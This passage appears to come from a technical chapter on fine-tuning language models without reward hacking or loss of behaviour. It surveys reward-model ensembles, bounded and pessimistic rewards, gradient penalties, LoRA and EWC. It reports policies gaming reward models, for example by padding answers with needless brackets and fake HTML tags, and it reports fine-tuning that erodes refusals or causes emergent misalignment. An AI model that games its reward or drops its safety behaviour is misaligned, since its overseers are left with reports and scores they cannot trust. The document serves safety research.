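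The lowest-score rule requires the ensemble members' scores to share a common baseline. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so training constrains only the difference between two scores, and a member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by any constant. If one member scores every response 10 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

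They also studied how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the SFT model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run reached 87.3 per cent, and one whose members came from five separate runs reached 90 per cent. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as the more conservative rules for combining them, and taking the lowest score generally did worse.

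Even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately, they all shared some errors. About 8 per cent of the responses in the human preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after RL against the ensemble, roughly 50 per cent were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality and omitted numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors, but the policy still converges to the one that is best under the shared bias.

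Shared errors are also a concern for ensembles that use less memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one language model several output layers and takes their lowest score. These ensemble members have even more in common than separate models that share a pretraining run.

### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r of a response with

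1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. Reward models trained on pairs use this same function to predict people's choices, so the new reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88, a lead of 5 earns 0.993, and no lead can earn more than 1. The curve is steepest at zero, where training starts, so the policy learns quickly at first and gains little from chasing extreme scores later.

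They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared the checkpoints after one pass through the prompts. The length-adjusted win rate below is against the SFT model, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

| Training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Scores clipped to one standard deviation around their running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
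| One reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Scores rescaled between their running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Fu and colleagues' bounded reward | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean as the policy's scores increased. In a second pass, win rates fell for rescaling and weight averaging but stayed high for the bounded reward. All these runs kept a KL penalty with a β of 0.005, so they don't show that a bound can replace the penalty.

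The benefit of bounding the reward also depends on the algorithm. Part of the benefit with PPO comes from helping its value model, which predicts very large rewards poorly. GRPO has no value model, so the bound helped less. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with the unshaped reward and ended near 62 per cent with the bounded one. GRPO may also undo some of the bound when it divides by each group's standard deviation, since two responses that earn 0.990 and 0.999 can end up as far apart as two that earn 0.1 and 0.9.

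A bound limits the reward for an exploit, but the exploit still has the highest reward. In the earlier three-response example, the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit had rewards of 0, 1 and 5. With the ordinary answer as the reference response, the bounded rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. At β = 1, the optimal policy uses the exploit 1.5 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent with the unbounded rewards. At β = 0.04, it still uses the exploit 96 per cent of the time. The bound gives the developer more time to stop training, but Fu and colleagues found that it did little to improve the best checkpoint.

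### Making the reward model pessimistic

A reward model can also learn to give low scores where it has little evidence. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, set this up as a game. One player looks for responses that score highly, and the other lowers the scores of whatever the first player finds. The reward model r minimises

( average score of the player's responses − average score of reference responses ) + c · ( error in predicting people's choices ).

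The second term stops the reward model from lowering scores that the human data support, and a larger c makes it less pessimistic.

Games like this are often unstable, because the first player has to keep retraining against a changing reward. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by not training that player. At each step, they sample 64 responses to a prompt from the SFT model and take the one with the highest current score. That response is the first player's best move among the 64, so only the reward model needs training.

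The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with a billion parameters. Policies were trained with PPO, with and without a KL penalty. A larger Qwen model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
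| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while training on the pessimistic one produced the best policy in the table. That policy beat the standard method by only 0.6 points, so pessimism replaced the KL penalty here without clearly improving on it. In direct comparisons with policies from six other methods, the pessimistic policy won between 50.1 and 72.0 per cent of the time. The gain was clearer without RL. When Xu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, the pessimistic one raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent.

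The theorem guarantees a good result if some reward model in the class being searched matches the true reward and the human data cover a good policy. It applies to picking the best of n responses, not to PPO. Picking the best of 64 moves a policy at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence from the reference, while the PPO policy ended up 114 nats away. An exploit that the SFT model produces once in a million responses would almost never appear among the 64, so the reward model would not learn to score that exploit lower.

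Other methods lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network predicts badly on unusual responses, so the method subtracts its prediction error from the reward as a penalty for novelty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises the distance between a response's features and the average for the SFT model, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the SFT model's responses vary little. Both methods assume that the reward model's score is unreliable when a response's features are unfamiliar. They therefore discourage good new answers, as a KL penalty does, and they miss exploits whose features look ordinary.

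If experts can label some responses, a developer can correct the errors directly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters which responses the experts label. In its example, a judge overrates some bad outputs that the base model rarely produces. If there are 100 such outputs, together making up a thousandth of the base model's responses, labeling 71,000 typical responses would very probably leave at least a dozen of the 100 uncorrected.

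The method draws responses from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. In the same example, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad output with 95 per cent probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with these labels reduced exploitation, but correcting it with labels on the base model's responses did not. The method assumes that the judge's assessments are never too far from the experts', which a developer usually can't verify.

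### Steering training towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward unchanged and steer training toward broad, flat peaks in it. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point, but gives the same answer 5 points when it has some extra brackets. The two answers are nearly equal in quality, so the jump must be an error. A policy that depends on this jump sits on a narrow peak, because a small change in its weights can stop it from adding the brackets and lose the reward. On a broad, flat peak, similar responses earn similar rewards, as they would if the reward were accurate.

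Ackermann and colleagues make part of this argument exact. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than d, but the proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than d, for a share P of the pairs that the policy produces. The reward model's loss in predicting preferences is then above the lowest possible loss by at least

2 ( s(K) − s(d) )² · P, with s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

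If K is 3, d is 0.5 and P is 10 per cent, the excess is at least 0.022. The rest of the argument links flatness in the weights to flatness across responses. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The theory therefore motivates the method, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

**Computing the penalty.** Let L(θ) be the training loss, which is minus the expected proxy reward, and let g be its gradient. Training minimises

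L(θ) + (γ/2) ‖g‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the second term needs second derivatives, which are expensive, so the method estimates it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute g on a batch of responses.
2. Temporarily move the weights to θ + εg, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses, and call it g′.
4. Restore the weights and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

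The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty takes effect near the top rather than at it. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 0.01 for a peak with a curvature of 1 and 100 for a peak with a curvature of 100. Training on random batches keeps the policy moving around the top, so the penalty is much larger on sharp peaks.

Ackermann and colleagues first looked at reference resets. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and then fell, and the reward model's loss on the current policy fell with it. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference to 78.1 per cent. They also helped in two of the three other models.

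They then compared four ways of training Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and judged the results against reference answers. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
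| Gradient penalty, no KL | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size. Two repeats of the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested how much this depended on the reward model. The gradient penalty did best again with the two weaker reward models, but with the strongest one, resets reached 42.4 per cent, the gradient penalty 40.2 and the plain KL penalty 38.5. The two-point gap between resets and the gradient penalty comes from one run each and could be chance, but the gradient penalty would plausibly matter less when the reward model has fewer errors to exploit.

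They also trained on school mathematics problems, with either an answer checker or a small language model as the judge. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Checker, 0.5B | Checker, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent. The comparison with KL is less reliable here than in the instruction-following runs, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for mathematics.

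The method can fail if the reward has a peak that is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues know of no reward like this, but a preference for long answers is a plausible candidate. If each extra sentence raises the reward slightly, similar responses get similar scores, so the gradient can't be used to detect the error.

### What an accurate reward leaves unprotected

None of these methods protects a skill that the reward doesn't score. Suppose that one weight, w, affects two of the mathematics assistant's behaviours:

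P(correct answer) = s(w) and P(refusing a dangerous request) = s(2.2 − w).

| w | Correct answers | Refusals | Squared gradient of the mathematics reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 0.063 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 0.008 |

The answer checker is always correct, yet training moves w from 0 to 2.2 and destroys the refusals. Five perfect checkers would agree on every score, and a bounded or pessimistic reward would still favour correct answers. The gradient penalty pushes slightly in the harmful direction, because the mathematics reward is flatter at 2.2. Changing a second weight might improve the mathematics without affecting refusals, but the reward doesn't favour that change over changing w.

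The published results leave mostly open whether a policy keeps skills outside the task it was trained on, since the evaluations cover only summaries, conversations and mathematics. The policy trained with the pessimistic reward model wrote good summaries at 114 nats from its reference, but this is not evidence that its other skills survived.

To test for the problem, the company should check the reward and the unscored skills separately. People can rate responses from several checkpoints to check the reward. The company can then test the skills by running the same refusal and translation prompts on the original model and each checkpoint. Detecting a fall in refusals from 90 to 87 per cent at three standard errors takes about 2,000 dangerous requests.

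A control run can then test whether reward errors are the cause. The company trains with no KL penalty on problems whose answers it can check exactly, and reads a sample of the solutions to confirm that the reward is sound. If refusals still fall, reward errors are not the main cause, and a better reward model won't restore them. The company would have to include refusals in training, through replay or a penalty on prompts the model should refuse, or restrict how the weights can change.

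## Restricting which weights can change

The simplest structural constraint is to freeze part of the model and train the rest. Suppose the company freezes the first 20 layers of a 32-layer assistant. For any text, including dangerous requests and French sentences the company never thought to test, the vectors leaving layer 20 are then identical to those in the reference model. But the 12 layers above can still learn to turn the same vectors into a different answer. Freezing the last layers instead protects even less, because the frozen layers then receive different vectors from the trained layers below.

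Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the developer train every layer, but limits how each one can change. For each weight matrix,

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

W₀ is the reference model's matrix, which stays frozen. If it has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a scale that the developer chooses. Training works as follows:

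1. The software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out identical to the reference.
2. For an input vector x, A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the layer's usual output, W₀x.
3. Training adjusts only A and B.
4. The developer then adds (α/r)BA to W₀, or stores A and B separately as an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the reference exactly.

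*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) explains that LoRA replaces the d × k trainable weights of a matrix with (d + k) × r, where r is the rank. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains (4096 + 4096) × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many.

### What rank limits and what it leaves free

Rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change. At rank 16, A reduces each input to 16 numbers, and the correction is always a weighted sum of B's 16 columns. Rank doesn't limit the size of the correction, since multiplying B by 100 makes every correction 100 times as large without changing the rank.

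A weight update that is small overall can still be large in a single direction. Suppose a 4096 by 4096 layer passes its input on unchanged. A full-rank update that enlarges every vector by 1 per cent has a size of 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A rank-1 update of the same size can enlarge vectors in one direction by 64 per cent and leave all vectors at right angles to it unchanged. If the model's refusals depend on that one direction, the rank-1 update is much more likely to affect them.

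He, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing the scale α by the rank r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, α stayed at 32 and the learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical at the start of training. Some developers set α to 2r instead, which cancels the division, so raising the rank makes the early updates larger and also adds directions in which the weights can change.

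Developers can also choose which layers get an adapter. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token's vector separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone learned much less than adapters on the MLP layers alone, even when the two had about the same number of trainable weights. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters gave no further benefit.

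Freezing the attention layers therefore reduces learning only slightly, but it may not protect refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), adapters on the MLP layers alone made a reasoning model safer, so MLP updates can probably remove safe behaviour too.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

LoRA has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several classification tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5 per cent against 59.5, because LoRA had learned less in the first place.

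A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, can have the same effect. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that an influential earlier study compared methods only at the learning rate where each learned best. In its own experiments, which varied the learning rate, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. These experiments included the small model GPT-2, trained with the same optimiser as in pretraining, so the result may not hold for every assistant.

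A poorly chosen learning rate can also make LoRA look worse at learning than it is. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. The gap closed for the one model where they tuned both learning rates with the same search. A comparison at a single learning rate gives only one point on each method's trade-off curve, so the choice of rate can affect which method looks better.

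### Using LoRA in place of a KL penalty

The workshop paper *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem and short experiments that support using LoRA without a KL penalty.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies:

KL ≤ μ · e^μ, with μ = √(rk) · ( ‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖ ).

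A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The limit leaves out terms that depend on the square of the learning rate. The proof first limits how much changes in A and B can alter the layer's raw output, and this step introduces the √r factor. It then shows that the logarithm of a probability changes by no more than the raw output does, and that the KL is at most the largest such change times the exponential of that change. If ΔA and ΔB stay the same size, quadrupling the rank doubles μ.

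In practice ΔA and ΔB also depend on the training settings. A second version of the limit takes this into account by replacing μ with

C · ( 2√r + √d + √k )², where C = η√k · G · t · (1 + η√k · G)ᵗ.

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and G is a limit on the gradient. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases the squared term by 30 per cent, from 17,424 to about 22,700. Doubling the number of steps more than doubles C. The learning rate and the length of training therefore matter more than the rank in this version.

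The theorem covers a single layer that gives yes-or-no answers and learns by plain gradient descent. In a real model, later layers can amplify a small change in an early one. The theorem also assumes that A and B both start as random matrices, whereas B normally starts at zero. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and offer the theorem as intuition rather than as a prediction for language models.

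The experiments trained three assistant models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 300-step runs covered six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.05). The table shows averages over the six ranks.

| Model | GSM8K score, no penalty | GSM8K score, with penalty | Minutes, no penalty | Minutes, with penalty | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 49.9 | 48.4 | 335 | 354 | 5% |
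| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.9 | 76.9 | 115 | 123 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.6 | 68.4 | 162 | 182 | 11% |

KL divergence from the reference grew with rank, and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed with the rank or the penalty. Dropping the penalty saved 5 to 11 per cent of the running time, but this saving is uncertain because Qwen at rank 128 took longer without the penalty (104 minutes) than with it (87 minutes). The paper's text gives the saving as roughly 7 to 20 per cent, but those figures appear to be minutes.

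They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. The reward combined points for format and for correct answers, averaged over the last 50 steps:

| Training | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0 | 3.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just under 4 | Just under 4 |

Both LoRA runs stayed about ten times closer to the reference than the matching full fine-tuning runs. Adding the KL penalty reduced KL only modestly, so low rank limited drift more than the penalty did for this model and these settings.

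However, every result comes from a single random seed, so the collapse of full fine-tuning could be due to chance. Many recipes train all the weights without a KL penalty and don't collapse. The learning rate may also explain part of the gap. Rottman and colleagues report one rate, whereas Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A single rate is therefore likely to be too low for LoRA or too high for full fine-tuning.

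The training run was also short, at three hundred steps, and the evaluations covered only mathematics and science. The company could take the result as a reason to try LoRA without a KL penalty, but not as evidence that its assistant would keep refusing dangerous requests.

### How much a low-rank update can learn

In RL, LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, and rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on a larger and harder set with Qwen3-8B, where both methods led the model to check its own work and backtrack.

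This is because RL provides very little information. If the reward indicates only whether an answer is right, each answer provides at most about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this Llama model has 3 million weights. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training.

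Supervised examples contain far more information than rewards, up to about one bit per token. Earlier research suggests that a network can store around two bits per weight, so a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights could store about 6 million bits. A dataset of 100 million tokens could contain many times that much. In the supervised experiments, low-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then more slowly once they ran short of capacity. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters of sufficient rank matched full fine-tuning.

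Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found a task where LoRA did much worse. They wrote flowcharts for booking travel, supporting Zoom users, and handling insurance claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated conversations that followed the flowcharts, and the researchers trained Qwen models on these with SFT. Claude then played the customer in 200 test conversations per model and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how correctly the model followed the procedure.

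| Procedure | Steps in flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models finished at least 95 per cent of the travel conversations, but often skipped decisions or failed to collect necessary information. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations, full fine-tuning still scored higher in every comparison, but by smaller margins. On insurance claims, for example, full fine-tuning scored 4.17 and rank-128 LoRA scored 3.33.

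Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA has too few directions for this kind of task. They measured the weight changes from full fine-tuning and found them spread over hundreds of directions. Even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43 to 51 per cent of the squared size of the change. They conclude that a different learning rate or optimiser couldn't have made LoRA work.

That conclusion is too strong, because LoRA doesn't have to reproduce the same weight changes. A different low-rank update might produce the same behaviour, and some of the full update may have no effect on behaviour. A lack of directions also can't explain why rank 128 did worse than rank 32 on travel booking, since a rank-128 adapter can represent any rank-32 update. The size of the updates may explain it. Both ranks used α = 2r and the same learning rate, so the early updates at rank 128 were probably about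 four times as large as at rank 32.

Limited storage isn't a good explanation either. Even at 3,000 tokens per conversation, the 1,912 travel conversations would contain about 6 million bits, while the smallest adapter had 13 million weights. By Thinking Machines' estimate, that should have been more than enough to store them.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. For supervised training, Thinking Machines measured how well the model predicts text. By that measure, LoRA also did slightly better than full fine-tuning on travel booking, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89 on held-out conversations, but it followed the procedure less well. A developer who trains an agent with LoRA should test whether it completes whole tasks correctly, because a model with a low loss can still fail to follow the procedure.

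### Low rank does not mean a small change in behaviour

If a rank-1 update is enough to improve a model's mathematics, it may also be enough to damage other behaviour. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues (both 2025) with showing that this can happen with a single rank-1 adapter.

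Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of harmful answers rose sharply. A rank-1 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix would have only 8,192 trainable numbers.

A short calculation shows how such a small update can have such a broad effect. Suppose a behaviour depends on whether a layer's output has a component along one direction, v, a vector of length 1. The update

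W = W₀ − v (vᵀW₀)

removes that component from every output. It has rank 1, with v as the single column of B and −vᵀW₀ as the single row of A. If a 4096 by 4096 layer's weights are spread evenly over all directions, the update is only 1/64 the size of W₀, or 1.6 per cent. Other layers can also write to the same direction, but a rank-1 update is enough to stop each of them.

Some safety behaviour seems to depend on very few directions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested several ranks on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning. This suggests that developers can add refusals with a small update, but also that a rank limit won't protect those refusals.

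In one experiment, lower ranks made the problem worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that were coherent and misaligned.

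| Weights trained | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 |
| All weights | 0.3 |

They suggest that the model already has an internal direction associated with malicious behaviour. When training can change only a few directions, strengthening this one is an easy way to make insecure code more likely, but it also affects answers about everything else. With more freedom, the model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. In one set of runs, full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, but slightly away from the malicious direction. Judging by distance alone would have wrongly identified the fully fine-tuned model as the more dangerous one.

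The pattern may not hold generally. Each LoRA figure in the table comes from one run, and the effect didn't appear in one of five rank-32 runs. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to the overall amount of training as well as to rank.

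Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent misalignment either. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, 25.1 per cent of answers were misaligned with LoRA and 22.1 per cent with full fine-tuning.

The company's mathematics problems contain nothing so harmful, but harmless data can also weaken safety under LoRA. For example, the three assistants became more likely to answer harmful requests after training on Dolly.

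### Learning rate, scale and training length

A rank says little about how far an adapter will move a model unless the developer also knows the learning rate, the scale and the length of training. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Since B starts at zero, its entries are at most about ηt after t steps. Early in training, each of the adapter's directions can therefore grow in proportion to

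(α/r) · η · t.

Rao and colleagues trained their rank-1 adapter with an α of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002. They also trained rank-32 adapters with an α of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. By this estimate, the single direction in the rank-1 adapter could grow 256 times as fast as each direction in a rank-32 adapter. The rank-1 adapter therefore restricted the direction of the weight change more tightly than the rank-32 adapters did, but it didn't restrict the size of the change more tightly.

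Changing the scale can partly substitute for changing the learning rate. Thinking Machines show that multiplying α by eight while dividing B's learning rate by eight leaves training with Adam essentially unchanged. Copying α from a published recipe without its learning rate can therefore produce a very different run. He, Ye and colleagues found in more than 3,000 experiments that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. If the learning rate is too low, LoRA may not learn at all, as happened with Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter at a rate of 0.000003.

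A model that stays close to the reference for 300 steps may not stay close for 3,000, because longer training allows more drift and the drift can speed up. While B is close to zero, changes in A have almost no effect on the model's output. As B grows, the same change in A has a larger effect, so the model can drift faster even at a constant learning rate.

The company should therefore try several learning rates and compare saved checkpoints on a trade-off curve, instead of relying on a low rank to preserve behaviour. For each checkpoint, it can record the size of (α/r)BA alongside the translation and refusal scores. It should also ask the model ordinary open questions and have someone read the answers. Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of the misalignment with a standard test of harmful requests, because the model's answers had changed mainly on harmless questions.

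## Penalising, projecting and averaging weight changes

A low rank restricts the directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it moves. Developers can limit the distance by penalising it during training or by averaging the trained weights with the reference model's. Projection instead blocks movement along directions that the developer has chosen to protect, and lets the weights move any distance in other directions.

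### Penalising squared distance

The simplest penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), adds the squared distance from the reference model's weights, θ₀, to the training loss:

loss = L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, split each update into two steps, where η is the learning rate:

1. Take an ordinary training step: θ̃ = θ − η∇L(θ).
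2. Pull the result back towards the reference: θ = θ̃ − ηλ(θ̃ − θ₀).

Ordinary weight decay, a standard setting in training software, has the same form but pulls the weights towards zero, so increasing it doesn't keep a model near its reference.

The penalty matters most in long runs. For a squared-error loss and a model whose output changes smoothly with its weights, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the distance after training time t is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. Without a penalty, the bound is the same constant times t. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the bound from 10 to 6.3 times the constant at t = 10, and from 100 to 10 times the constant at t = 100. If λ is too large, the model can't change enough to learn the task.

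They also describe a selective version, which applies the pull toward the reference only when moving further away would raise the training loss.

Plain distance counts a change to any weight equally, although some weights affect behaviour far more than others. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, moved the weights of CLIP image models by 2 per cent of their overall size in random directions. Even changes this small didn't reliably preserve accuracy on unfamiliar images.

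### Weighting the penalty by importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty:

loss = L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, so the penalty for moving a weight is larger if the reference's output is sensitive to it. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the Bayesian derivation. The probability of the weights given all the data is proportional to the probability of the new data under those weights times the probability of the weights given the old data. EWC approximates the second factor with a normal distribution centred on θ₀, and the Fisher information determines how steeply it falls in each direction. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that distribution.

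The Fisher information should come from examples of the behaviour to be kept rather than from the new task. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates it on samples that represent the abilities the model must retain. For EWC, the software computes the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for each example, squares every entry and averages the squares across examples. If the examples were mathematics problems instead, EWC would restrain the weights that must change to train the company's mathematics assistant.

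The earlier two-weight model shows the difference between the two penalties. Its Fisher information was 100 for weight a and 0.01 for weight b. Suppose the new task's loss is ½(Δa − 1)² + ½(Δb − 1)², so the task alone would move both weights by 1. The last column approximates KL as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

| Penalty | Change in a | Change in b | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50 |
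| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| L2-SP, λ = 70 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

L2-SP brings the KL down to 0.01 nats only by preventing almost all learning, while EWC reaches the same KL and still lets b move nearly all the way.

EWC can work well in language models. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score, and general abilities such as reasoning and coding with the average of eight tests. They also tested whether the model still followed instructions about the translation, such as using a formal tone, changing the grammatical gender, or making the text shorter or longer.

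| Training | Translation quality | General abilities | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, Fisher from general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, Fisher from translation instructions | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Selective pull towards the starting weights | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |

EWC with Fisher information from 10,000 general instructions reduced the drop in general abilities from 11.0 points to 1.7 without lowering translation quality. But it barely helped the model follow instructions about the translation, even when the Fisher information came from examples of those instructions.

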